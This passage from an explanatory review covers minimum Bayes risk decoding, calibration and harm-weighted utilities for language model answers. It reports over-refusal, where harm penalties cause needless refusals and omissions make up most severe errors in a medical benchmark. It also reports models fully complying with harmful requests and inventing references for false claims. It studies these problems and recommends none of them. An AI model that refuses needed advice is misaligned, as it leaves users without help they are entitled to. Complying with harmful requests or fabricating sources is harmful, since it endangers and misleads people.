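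To measure how often the problem occurs, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 artificial sets of samples with OLMo 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model. Each set contained several clusters of 25 responses, with each cluster answering the same prompt in a different way. The clusters differed in conversational purpose (a question or an offer, for example) in a third of the sets, in emotion in another third, and in format in the rest. They then checked whether the text that MBR decoding selected from the whole set was also the one it would select from that text's cluster alone. It was in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT.

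Results varied, with BLEURT matching more than half the time for emotion (51%) and format (53%). A random pick from a cluster would match only 4% of the time, so both metrics retain considerable information. The test counts a close second-best as a failure, but the whole ranking within a cluster was also nearly unrelated to the ranking over all samples, with average correlations of 0.08 for BERTScore and 0.14 for BLEURT. The even split between clusters probably makes the problem look more common than it is, because a real model may strongly favor one kind of answer.

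Eikema and colleagues propose three changes to the utility:

- **Cut-off.** Any similarity below a threshold becomes zero or a small constant. With a threshold of 0.7 in the invented example, an email averages 0.43, a list of steps 0.30 and the mixture 0.17.
- **Clustering.** A program groups the samples by kind and runs MBR decoding within the largest group.
- **Structure embeddings.** A network trained to recognize kinds of answer measures how alike two samples are in kind, and the decoder multiplies their ordinary similarity by that number.

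On the artificial sets, the cut-off raised the share of cluster-best selections by 11.7 percentage points with BERTScore and 5.6 with BLEURT. Clustering raised it by 37.3 and 27.7 points, and structure embeddings by 38.7 and 29.3. Both clustering and structure embeddings used a network trained on labeled examples of the same kinds of variation.

Results on ordinary instructions were mixed. The experiments drew 30 samples per prompt from OLMo 2 and used BERTScore as the basic utility. Prometheus compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and with those of GPT-4o on MT-Bench.

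| Benchmark | Ordinary MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Structure embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The increase to 90.0% is a difference of 11 of MT-Bench's 80 questions, and the same method reduced performance on the other two tests. A 90% win rate for a 13-billion-parameter model over GPT-4o also raises doubts about the judge. Eikema and colleagues' explanation predicts larger gains on prompts whose samples vary more in structure, but they found no clear trend when they tested this. The artificial sets show that averaging can select a poor compromise, but how often this makes answers worse in ordinary use is unknown.

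Removing comparisons between clusters could backfire when the utility is weighted by harm. In the earlier medicine example, answers that mean "yes" and "no" would fall into separate clusters. If the "yes" cluster were larger, clustering would ignore the possibility that "no" is right, which is when a harm-weighted utility would penalize answering "yes".

### Answers made of parts

When an answer is a set of items, a program can avoid bad compromises by deciding on each item separately. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* does this for questions with several correct answers. The loss counts each wrong item and each missing item as one error. If an item appears in a share p of the samples, including it has an expected loss of 1 − p and leaving it out has an expected loss of p, so the best response contains every item found in at least half of the samples.

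The experiments used 20 samples per prompt from four models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. With the smallest Gemma 3 model, beam search averaged 0.89 errors per question, the single sample with the lowest expected loss averaged 0.84, and the constructed set averaged 0.73. With the largest Qwen 3 model, the figures were 0.58, 0.55 and 0.53. The advantage on sets of answers was largest when the samples varied most. For summarization, each summary was treated as a set of relations between people, places and things, and only relations found in at least half of the samples were kept. This also brought all four models closer to the reference summaries than beam search did. Scores for factual consistency with the source rose by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

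In other comparisons, selecting by likelihood did about as well. On trivia questions with one answer, error rates for beam search and the Bayes decision differed by at most half a percentage point for every model. Their COMET scores for translation were the same to three decimal places. Even on questions with several answers, the Bayes decision beat beam search by at most 0.03 on the F1 score, which balances wrong items against missing ones differently.

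The half-agreement rule can also return nothing. If the question is which oceans border the United States, and three samples list the Pacific, the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean respectively, each ocean appears in only a third of the samples, and the best response is the empty set. This avoids the wrong answer but omits two correct ones. The loss weights wrong and missing items equally, but other weights are possible. If a wrong item were weighted nine times as heavily as a missing one, an item would need to appear in at least 90% of the samples.

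*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies MBR decoding to models that mark the faulty parts of a translation as major or minor errors. Its score, SoftF1, gives each character in a major error twice the weight of one in a minor error. The paper tests four language models on translations from 2024 in three language directions, with human annotations as the standard. With 256 candidates, SoftF1 ranged across the models from 0.905 to 0.926 for the most likely annotation and from 0.932 to 0.938 for MBR decoding. Training Llama 3.3 70B with DPO on the MBR selections raised its greedy decoding score from 0.922 to 0.938.

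SoftF1 both selected and graded these annotations, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge favors their method. On the older F1 score for this task, Llama's result fell from 0.531 to 0.513, while the other three models improved. Counts of major errors are more independent of the metric. Human annotators marked about 9,000, Llama's most likely annotations contained 18,900, and MBR decoding reduced this to 13,100. Scoring the same kind of candidates against the human annotation instead of against other samples raised SoftF1 to 0.981. Better annotations were therefore available, but the model's own samples were poor references for identifying them. Increasing the number of candidates from 256 to 1,024 added only 0.002.

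SoftF1 is symmetric, so it penalizes missing a major error as much as inventing one. Its weights reflect how bad a translation error is, but they don't estimate what might happen to a reader who relies on the text.

### Answering less often when the premise is false

In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) extend the use of agreement between samples to free text. Their method, ConGrs, aligns five answers word by word with an algorithm developed for comparing biological sequences. Stretches that occur in all five become fixed points. A second language model groups the differing passages between them by meaning, and the program keeps any passage whose meaning appears in a large enough share of the answers. The second model then repairs the grammar, but is instructed to abstain if the remaining text is too fragmentary to make sense.

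This isn't MBR decoding, because it makes separate decisions about passages and has no explicit utility for the complete answer. But it tests whether agreement between samples can reveal when a model should not answer. Ghosh and colleagues used 250 questions that assumed something false and 250 requests for scientific references to support false claims. Abstention was the right response to all of them. The share of prompts that got an answer was:

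| Method | False premise, Qwen2.5-72B | False premise, Llama-3.3-70B | False references, Qwen2.5-72B | False references, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single sample | 25% | 62% | 76% | 28% |
| Ordinary MBR | 22% | 62% | 75% | 24% |
| ConGrs, three of five must agree | 11% | 27% | 11% | 8% |

Ordinary MBR decoding barely helped because, when all five samples answer the question, it can only choose among those answers, even if they contradict one another. ConGrs can discard the contradictory details and then abstain because too little is left. On the false premises, ConGrs also reduced the hallucination score, an automatic measure of fabricated content, from 0.17 to 0.07 for Qwen and from 0.46 to 0.17 for Llama.

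A system that refused every question would get a perfect score on these prompts, so the results also need checking on questions that should be answered. Short biographies provide a partial check. On average, 68% of the claims in Qwen's biographies were true, but the figure was 31% for the people on whom ConGrs abstained under a looser rule that required two of five answers to agree. ConGrs therefore tended to abstain on people the model knew little about. It also left out correct material. In a comparison on 25 biographies, it averaged 19.0 true and 8.6 false claims, while a more compute-intensive method that checks claims one by one averaged 27.3 true and 20.8 false. Which method is better depends on how heavily false claims are penalized.

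Using a different kind of model can help more than aggregating samples. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, responded to only 4% of the questions with false premises, but it supplied references for 83% of the false claims. As with voting, agreement among samples does not protect against a mistake they share.

### Which studies measured harm

None of these experiments measured harm to people who acted on an output. Ghosh and colleagues came closest. They counted fabricated content and answers to questions the model should have declined, but they relied on automatic graders and weighted every fabrication equally, so an invented reference on a trivial subject counted as much as one that supported a dangerous treatment.

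The evidence for gains in quality also relies heavily on automatic metrics. Sakai and colleagues graded outputs with the same metric used to select them, and Eikema and colleagues used Prometheus and no human raters. The structured-answer results used reference answers from outside the model, which is a firmer standard, but the improvements were clearest on the losses that the method minimized. Only Wu and colleagues asked people to compare outputs, and their firmest result from those comparisons was for trained models.

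Wu and colleagues also tested their trained models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The smaller model's score rose from 51.6 to 52.6 and the larger model's fell from 48.4 to 47.4, so better instruction following did not consistently improve truthfulness. The utility's rubric listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, but it had no specific criterion for truthfulness and did not mention safety.

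## What the samples stand for: other answers or states of the world

MBR decoding scores an answer by comparing it with other texts the model might have written. Whether the answer does harm usually depends on facts about the world, such as whether two medicines interact, or whether the person asking about a dose is a nurse or someone in distress. The samples carry information about these facts only indirectly, so high average similarity to the samples is no evidence that an answer is safe.

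### Agreement can favor the harmful answer

Suppose someone makes a request that a model should refuse, and 70% of the model's samples paraphrase the same harmful answer while 30% refuse. If two texts with the same message have a similarity of 0.8 and any other two have 0, a harmful answer has an average similarity to the samples of 0.56 and a refusal has 0.24, so MBR decoding returns a harmful answer. With the shares reversed, it would return a refusal by the same margin, because a similarity utility favors the majority's message regardless of whether it is harmful.

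Mixed samples of this kind do occur. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses with different labels, though some of these differences were probably errors by the judge. One request for harmful instructions got 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 responses that fully complied.

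Refusals made up 78.5% to 92.5% of responses, depending on the model, so following the majority would usually remove an occasional harmful answer. But where most samples comply, it would make the harmful answer more consistent. Larsen did not test MBR decoding, and many of the unstable requests concerned copyrighted text, where refusing is less clearly right.

A best-of-N score can penalize a text that is harmful no matter who reads it, but it is based on less of the relevant information when the harm depends on the situation.

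### Averaging over states

In decision theory, the unknown facts on which the value of a choice depends are called states. A decision about harm needs their probabilities, and the rule looks the same as before except that states replace the pseudo-references:

best answer = the h that maximizes Σₛ P(s | x) × u(h, s)

Here u(h, s) is the value of returning candidate h when s is the true state. Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, use this rule to choose tutoring replies and peer reviews. They describe ordinary MBR decoding as the case where the set of states is the set of all texts. A short list of states also reduces the number of utility scores the decoder needs. It needs 128 for 64 candidates and two states, but 4,096 to score 64 samples against one another.

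In the medicine example, the two states are that the combination is safe and that it is dangerous. The table uses invented utilities and a 10% probability of danger.

| Answer | If safe (90%) | If dangerous (10%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can take both" | 1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| "No, don't combine them" | −1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| "Ask a pharmacist first" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The referral has the highest expected utility, even though the combination is probably safe. If p is the probability of danger, "yes" has an expected utility of 1 − 21p, so it is the best answer only when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. The share of samples that say "yes" affects the calculation only if someone uses it to estimate p.

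A sampled text can sometimes stand for a state directly. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) describes a system that suggests code and highlights the parts the programmer may need to change. The unknown state is the program the user intends to write. Because that program is itself a text, each sample from a code model can serve as one possible intention. In a simple version of the utility function, a correct token scores 1 if it is unmarked and, say, 0.7 if it is marked as doubtful. A wrong token scores −1 if unmarked but only −0.3 if marked, because the user is already checking it. Considered on its own, a token with probability p of being right has an expected utility of 2p − 1 unmarked and p − 0.3 marked, so marking it is better whenever p is below 0.7.

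On three programming tasks, this gave a better balance of correct and incorrect predictions than methods based on token probabilities. But Johnson and colleagues assume that the model samples each possible program about as often as users want it. If the model is overconfident, wrong code goes unmarked. The medicine question lacks even this direct link between samples and states, because whether two drugs interact does not depend on what people write about them.

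### Where the probabilities could come from

The state probabilities have to be calibrated, so that states given a probability of 10% turn out to be true about 10% of the time. Suppose the real chance of danger in the table is 10% but the decoder uses 2%. It then calculates an expected utility of 0.58 for "yes" and returns that answer, although the true figure is −1.1. A large penalty puts the decision threshold close to zero, where even an error of eight percentage points, which would hardly matter for many purposes, can reverse the decision.

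Researchers often measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. If a model is 80% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.2.

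The probabilities can come from a classifier trained to predict the state. Daheim and Gurevych trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the scores that reviewers would give a paper and the strategy a tutor would choose. It was right for about 30% to 33% of papers and 47% of tutoring moments. A classifier with low accuracy can still be well calibrated if it spreads its probability sensibly over several plausible scores. A larger model that they prompted instead of training was less accurate and less well calibrated. It was right about 24% of the time on one set of papers, yet put nearly all its probability on a single score.

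Another option is to ask the model how likely each state of the world is. *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a method for decisions under uncertainty, has a language model list the unknown factors that matter and rate each possible value from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A program turns these ratings into numbers. The model then ranks possible outcomes to supply a utility, and code finds the action with the highest expected utility. One test consisted of 120 choices about which fruit a farmer should plant. The forecasts had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 and 0.14 for Claude 3.

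The forecasts made little difference to most of the decisions. With GPT-4, DeLLMa chose the best fruit 60.0% of the time, and 58.3% when Liu and colleagues replaced its forecasts with equal probabilities. Only Claude 3's accuracy dropped much, from 40.8% to 32.5%. DeLLMa also treats the unknown factors as independent, which would be dangerous in medicine, where old age and kidney disease often occur together and add to each other's risks.

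A model's stated confidence can be far too high. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions. ECE calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters averaged 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the instruction-tuned ones in their normal chat format. When the tuned models were asked to state their confidence as a percentage, ECE averaged 0.61.

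That last figure comes from a demanding test in which the models rated all four options, each presented as their own answer, and three of the four were wrong. Presenting the options this way caused part of the error. When the same answer appeared in the user's message instead, stated confidence fell by an average of 18 percentage points and ECE by 0.18. A system that asks a model about a state should therefore avoid presenting the claim as the model's own, although this removes only part of the overconfidence.

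Sample frequencies are a third source, and they are surprisingly reliable, at least for base models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were no worse than large ones.

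Their explanation comes from the training objective. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from it would lower the training loss, and training should make such an easy correction. But the model can only make this shift if it can predict its likely answer before it writes the first word. It can't do this on hard problems that it reasons through step by step, and base models that reasoned through mathematics were poorly calibrated. They were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

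Further training can also break calibration, since it rewards preferred answers instead of matching the frequency of text. In one family of models, the base version and a version trained on example conversations were better calibrated than a third version also trained with DPO. Deployed assistants usually combine preference or reward training with long reasoning, so the share of their samples with the answer "safe" is a doubtful estimate of the probability of safety. A refusal is even harder to interpret because it gives no information about whether the drugs interact.

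Even a low ECE may not be enough for a harm-weighted decision. If one drug combination in fifty is dangerous, a classifier that gives every combination a 0% chance of danger has an ECE of only 0.02 but misses every dangerous combination. A harm-weighted decision needs probabilities that separate dangerous cases from safe ones and are accurate near the decision threshold. ECE can hide failures in either respect because it averages over all predictions.

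### Averaging over several plausible models

A single model's samples show how it divides its probability among texts, but not how much that division would change if training had gone slightly differently. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, extend the expectation to cover this. They treat the model's weights, θ, as uncertain and average over a distribution q of weights that are plausible given the training data:

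best output = the h that maximizes Σ P̄(y | x) × u(h, y), summed over all y, where P̄(y | x) is the average of P(y | x, θ) over θ drawn from q

In practice they draw a few sets of weights, usually four, and combine them in one of three ways:

- **Pooling.** All the models' samples go into one set, and the decoder compares every sample with every other.
- **Separate scoring.** The decoder compares samples only within each model's own set and then adds up the utilities for each output. This needs a quarter as many comparisons as pooling for four sets of the same size.
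- **Token averaging.** The models write together, averaging their next-token probabilities at every step. This requires access to those probabilities, whereas the other two methods need only samples.

Daheim and colleagues obtained the weights in two ways. The first method learns a mean and a variance for each weight during a single training run, then draws four sets of weights from the resulting distribution. The second takes more compute because it trains four models independently, with different random seeds. The table gives BLEU scores for pooling, and all columns in a row use the same number of utility comparisons. The fine-tuned model was Gemma-2B, and the others were smaller translation models that used beam search to find candidates.

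| Translation task | One model | Four draws from one training run | Four training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, fine-tuned | 19.7 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Turkish to English, fine-tuned | 15.3 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| English to German, trained from scratch | 27.5 | 27.5 | 29.0 |
| German to English, trained from scratch | 36.1 | 35.8 | 38.3 |
| English to Bemba, trained from scratch | 19.7 | 19.5 | 21.3 |

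The draws that took little compute helped after fine-tuning but not when models were trained from scratch, where only independent training runs improved the scores. The gains were larger when the combined models gave more varied outputs. The evidence was weaker on news summaries. A conventionally trained single model scored 27.5 on an automatic test of factual consistency, and the four sequence-based versions scored 26.1, 27.4, 27.5 and 32.9.

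The fine-tuning experiments also cover only part of what a model might be wrong about. Training changed about 0.9 million added parameters and left Gemma's 2.5 billion original weights fixed. The draws therefore differ in how they perform the new task but mostly share what the model had already learned, which would include a mistaken belief about a medicine. Combining models from different developers could capture more of that uncertainty. On one translation task, pooling samples from three such models gave a BLEU score of 29.1, compared with an average of 24.6 for a single model, though it used nine times as many comparisons.

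The expectation in these experiments is over texts, with BERTScore and BLEU as the utilities, but the same averaging would work for states of the world. Suppose four models put the probability that a drug combination is dangerous at 1%, 1%, 2% and 20%. Three of these estimates are below the 4.8% threshold in the medicine example, so a majority vote would return "yes". The average is 6%, which is above the threshold and leads to the referral. Averaging lets one model's high estimate change the decision when a majority vote would not. But if all four models learned the same false claim from similar training data, the average will reflect that error.

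### Using expected utility to decide when not to answer

Daheim and colleagues also tested expected utility as a signal for when to abstain, in a setting called selective prediction. The system ranks the inputs by a score, answers only the top share, and leaves the rest to, for example, a human expert. If the score is informative, average quality should rise as the system answers fewer inputs.

They compared two scores on German-to-English translation: the expected utility of the selected output and the average expected utility of all the candidates. Both worked when the candidates came from ancestral sampling, and the average did slightly better. Even a single model gave a useful ranking, and combining models improved it. When the candidates came from beam search, the single-model version failed completely. Beam search tends to return near-copies of one translation, which probably makes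 every input look certain. Scoring each model's candidates separately was much more reliable, especially with independently trained models.

With a similarity utility, this method abstains when the samples disagree, so like voting, it misses errors that all the samples share. In the opening example, a prompt for which every sample gave the harmful answer would score 0.8, higher than the prompt with a 70–30 split, so the system would be more likely to answer it. For expected utility to reflect harm, the utility has to include harm, and the average has to be taken over states of the world in which the answer could cause harm.

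### Thirty-two reports on the same X-ray

The difference between outputs and states is more concrete in medical reports, because each report makes claims about findings that a patient either has or doesn't have. *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) kept the sampled reports fixed and changed the objective used to make decisions from them. The study ran 13 generator configurations on each of two chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR (1,432 test images) and IU-Xray (446 test images). Each generator wrote 32 reports per image at a temperature of 0.5, and an automatic labeler recorded which of 14 findings each report asserted.

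If 8 of the 32 reports say there is fluid around the lungs, the vote rate for that finding is 25%. As Zhao and colleagues put it, vote rates summarize what the reports assert. They are not probabilities that the patient has the finding. The labels treat a finding as absent whether a report rules it out, calls it uncertain or never mentions it, so a low rate may only mean that the generator seldom mentions it. A high rate can be equally misleading, because all 32 reports come from one generator looking at one image and can share a misreading.

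To turn votes into decisions, they set a single threshold for each generator. Under majority rule, a finding needs at least 17 of 32 votes. They also chose thresholds on separate development images to maximize one of two versions of the F1 score. Macro-F1 averages the scores of the individual findings, so rare findings count as much as common ones. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common findings count more.

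The best thresholds for macro-F1 and micro-F1 were far apart. On MIMIC-CXR, they were 2 to 8 votes for macro-F1 and 6 to 24 for micro-F1, depending on the generator. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL, lowering the threshold from 17 votes to 3 on the same samples raised average recall, the share of true findings that the model reported, from 33% to 59%. Average precision, the share of reported findings that were correct, fell from 53% to 33%.

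Across all 13 generators, thresholds chosen for macro-F1 raised it above majority rule by an average of 0.064 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.055 on IU-Xray. On IU-Xray, they also lowered micro-F1 by 0.142, and the best threshold for 11 of the 13 generators was a single vote out of 32, which shows how poorly vote rates matched probabilities. But for 7 of the 13, the chosen threshold did no better on macro-F1 than asserting every finding for every patient, so some of the apparent gain came from asserting more findings.

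The choice of utility had a similar effect on ordinary MBR decoding, which returns one of the 32 reports. On MIMIC-CXR, Zhao and colleagues compared two utilities, agreement about findings and the word-overlap score ROUGE-L. Selecting by ROUGE-L raised that score by 0.037 but lowered macro-F1 for the findings by 0.024, and macro-F1 fell for every generator.

They also tried a method closer to the state-based rule. For each finding, they trained a model on the image and the sampled reports to estimate the probability that the finding was present, without assuming that these estimates were calibrated. A program then either chose the best combination of findings from those in the 32 reports or decided on each finding freely. With weights aimed at macro-F1, deciding freely on IU-Xray raised the average number of asserted findings per image from 1.13 to 9.82, and only 3% to 9% of the added findings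 were correct. Some thresholds had fallen below one in a hundred million, so the program would report those findings at almost any estimated probability. A decoder with a very large penalty for missed dangers could fail in the same way.

Another model then turned the chosen findings into a written report, which introduced new errors. The generated text included only 35% of the findings it was supposed to assert when the IU-Xray decisions contained those many false alarms, compared with 87% when the decisions were aimed at micro-F1. This step can also correct mistakes. In one MIMIC-CXR test, it removed 488 false findings, but also 215 true ones.

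The table compares complete reports based on samples from Qwen2.5-VL. The F1 scores are micro-F1 for five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. GREEN is an automatic score for report quality. The last row shows results for free decisions aimed at micro-F1.

| Method | F1, MIMIC-CXR | F1, IU-Xray | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.573 | 0.073 | 0.487 | 0.573 |
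| MBR, word overlap | 0.578 | 0.000 | 0.498 | 0.599 |
| Decisions on findings, then text | 0.672 | 0.358 | 0.482 | 0.535 |

On IU-Xray, MBR decoding improved the quality score but correctly identified no cases of the five conditions. Presumably most reports in the pool described healthy lungs, so the report most like the others did too. Deciding on the findings directly detected many more cases, but the resulting text scored lower for quality. The comparison doesn't isolate the decision rule, because the direct method also used labeled training images and a second fine-tuned model. F1 also doesn't reflect how dangerous a missed condition is, and no clinician judged the reports.

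## Writing harm into the utility function

To make a decoder avoid harm, its designer has to say what harm is and how much it matters. The simplest utility gives each answer one score for expected benefit and another for expected harm, then combines them:

score = benefit − w × harm

Here w is the harm weight, the amount of benefit needed to offset one unit of harm. Expected harm, like expected utility, is an average over states of the world.

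### What the harm weight changes

Suppose someone asks for medical advice and the decoder can return a plain answer, an answer with a caution, or a refusal. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Answer | Benefit | Expected harm | Score, w = 0.25 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 8.75 | 5 | −40 |
| Cautioned | 8 | 1 | 7.75 | 7 | −2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

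The plain answer wins until w reaches 0.5, where 10 − 5w equals 8 − w. The cautioned answer then wins until w reaches 8, so the exact weight makes no difference within that range. Above 8, the refusal wins.

Errors in the harm estimates are harder to tolerate. If the decoder underestimates the danger tenfold, the expected harms become 0.5 and 0.1, the first switch moves from w = 0.5 to w = 5, and the second moves from w = 8 to w = 80. A designer who set w to 1 would then get the plain answer, with a true score of 5, instead of the cautioned one, with a true score of 7. A larger weight would compensate, but it would cause needless refusals on prompts where the harm estimates were right.

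Scoring the refusal at zero is also an assumption. If refusing leaves the user without advice they need, it might have an expected harm of 2 and a score of −2w. That is below 8 − w for every positive w, so increasing the weight on harm would never make the decoder refuse.

### Harm from leaving something out

Medical evidence supports counting the harm of saying too little. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured how often advice from language models could injure a patient if a doctor followed it exactly. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases adapted from questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. Doctors rated 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9, where 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm (an error of commission) and 9 means that leaving it out could (an error of omission).

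The 2026 version of the study focused on 20 notable language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. A utility that penalized only dangerous recommendations would therefore miss most of the severe errors on this benchmark. A large enough penalty would also lead the decoder to give no advice, which was the worst option in the comparison.

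These rates come from a scoring rubric and don't count actual injuries. The automatic grader often marked an action as omitted when the answer only implied it, and many omissions concerned counseling or follow-up. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so doing nothing is probably less dangerous for the questions people usually ask a chatbot.

The ratings also assume that the reader follows the advice exactly. In a randomized part of the study, 101 doctors wrote plans for six cases each. They scored higher with access to GPT-5.4, but often left out appropriate recommendations the model gave them. How much harm an answer causes depends on what its reader does next, which a score for the text alone can't capture.

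### Whose harm, and on what scale

NOHARM's raters considered only medical harm to the patient and ignored costs to the patient or the health system. That is a sensible limit for a medical benchmark, but a general assistant also gets requests that would benefit the user and harm someone else. If the utility function reflects only the user's interests, it counts the benefit of instructions for defrauding a stranger but not the harm to the stranger.

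Severity ratings usually come as categories, but a decoder needs numbers. NOHARM weights mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24, so 24 mild errors count as much as one severe error. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues chose these values because small changes to them hardly altered the ranking of the models. This makes the ranking dependable, but it isn't evidence that patients would accept 24 mild harms to avoid a severe one, and a decoder's choices depend on such trade-offs.

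The way raters' opinions are combined also affects the penalty. Three doctors rated each action, and for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions their ratings fell within a three-point range. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed, and otherwise it moved down one category. This rule keeps a benchmark from exaggerating severity, but in a decoder it would let one dissenting doctor cut a penalty from 24 to 8.

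In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) assign penalties to actions instead of categories of harm. Their system chooses what to do after a classifier has processed a medical image. If the patient has melanoma, the penalty is 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for a dermatology referral, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for an urgent specialist appointment. They separately define a serious error as choosing routine follow-up for a patient with either of two skin cancers. A designer therefore can't make the results look safer by adjusting the penalties, because they don't affect which errors count as serious.

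Doctors can't rate every candidate as a decoder produces it, so a learned model would have to assign most of the scores. NOHARM's automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with one another. But it only had to match answers to actions that doctors had already rated, which is easier than judging the harm of an unfamiliar answer.

### Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

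Harm also needs a baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common definition in philosophy: an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To turn this into a number, they compare the action taken, a, with a default action, d. If the action led to the outcome y,

harm = Σ P(d would have led to y′, given a and y) × max(0, U(d, y′) − U(a, y)), summed over all y′

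U is the utility of the person affected. The maximum keeps only the cases where the default would have been better. Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Averaging over an action's possible outcomes gives its expected harm and benefit before anyone takes it.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

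| Per 100 patients | Survivors | Survive, but would have died untreated | Die, but would have lived untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

80 patients survive under either treatment, so a utility function that counts only survivors scores them equally. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the first treatment because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

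The tie follows from their first theorem, which states that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. That difference is 30 − 0 for the first treatment and 40 − 10 for the second. Adding equal amounts of benefit and harm leaves expected utility unchanged, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to the addition. Richens and colleagues call this harm indifference, although the agent still counts each unit of harm as canceling one unit of benefit.

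To make harm count for more, they propose a harm-penalized utility:

V = U − λ × harm

The number λ is called harm aversion. With λ = 1, treatment 1 still scores 80 and treatment 2 drops to 70. By the first theorem, maximizing the expected value of V means maximizing benefit − (1 + λ) × harm, so the harm weight w in the earlier example corresponds to 1 + λ. If benefit and harm are in the same units, ordinary expected utility (λ = 0) has a harm weight of 1 and selects the cautioned answer. The plain answer is selected only if λ is below −0.5, which amounts to a preference for harm, and the refusal only if λ is above 7.

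Richens and colleagues applied the penalty to a statistical model of how patients respond to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. In the model, taking somewhat less than the most effective dose reduced expected harm by 90%, while symptoms improved on average only 2% less. When utility is already near its maximum, a small further gain can bring a lot of harm, at least if the model of harm is right.

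The default needs as much thought as λ. By definition, the default action does no harm, so a refusal is harmless if the default is to give no answer, but can do harm if the default is the advice a competent doctor would give. Richens and colleagues make the same distinction between a passing stranger who doesn't treat a patient and a doctor who neglects a duty to do so. They leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition. That choice can change the decision of any agent except one with no harm aversion, for which changing the default shifts every action's score by the same amount.

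### Why avoiding risk is different from avoiding harm

Penalizing uncertain results requires no default, but it can fail to produce the same caution. Richens and colleagues show this with an investor, Alice, whose $80 investment has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return her $80.

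The clever trade can't hurt her, but an assistant that maximizes the expected return minus λ times the return's variance never chooses it for any λ. At λ = 0.004, for example, the trade scores 110 − 0.004 × 10,000 = 70 and canceling scores 80. The assistant cancels an investment that would probably have made money because the variance penalty treats the market's fluctuations the same as losses the assistant causes. An assistant that penalizes harm relative to leaving the investment alone never lowers her expected return.

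A penalty on variance causes a similar problem when the model answers a seriously ill person. The person's outcome is uncertain whatever the model writes, and the penalty would count that uncertainty against a helpful answer.

Another theorem in the same paper extends the problem to every objective that scores only an action, its context and its observed outcome, including a reward model learned from human feedback. If the user's utility depends on outcomes, there is always some change in the environment after which maximizing the objective causes needless harm, meaning that another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The proof constructs two environments that give each action the same outcome statistics but differ in how many people it harms. Each action therefore has the same expected score in both environments, so maximizing the objective leads to the same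 choice in both, and in one of them that choice is needlessly harmful. The theorem doesn't show how often such changes occur in practice.

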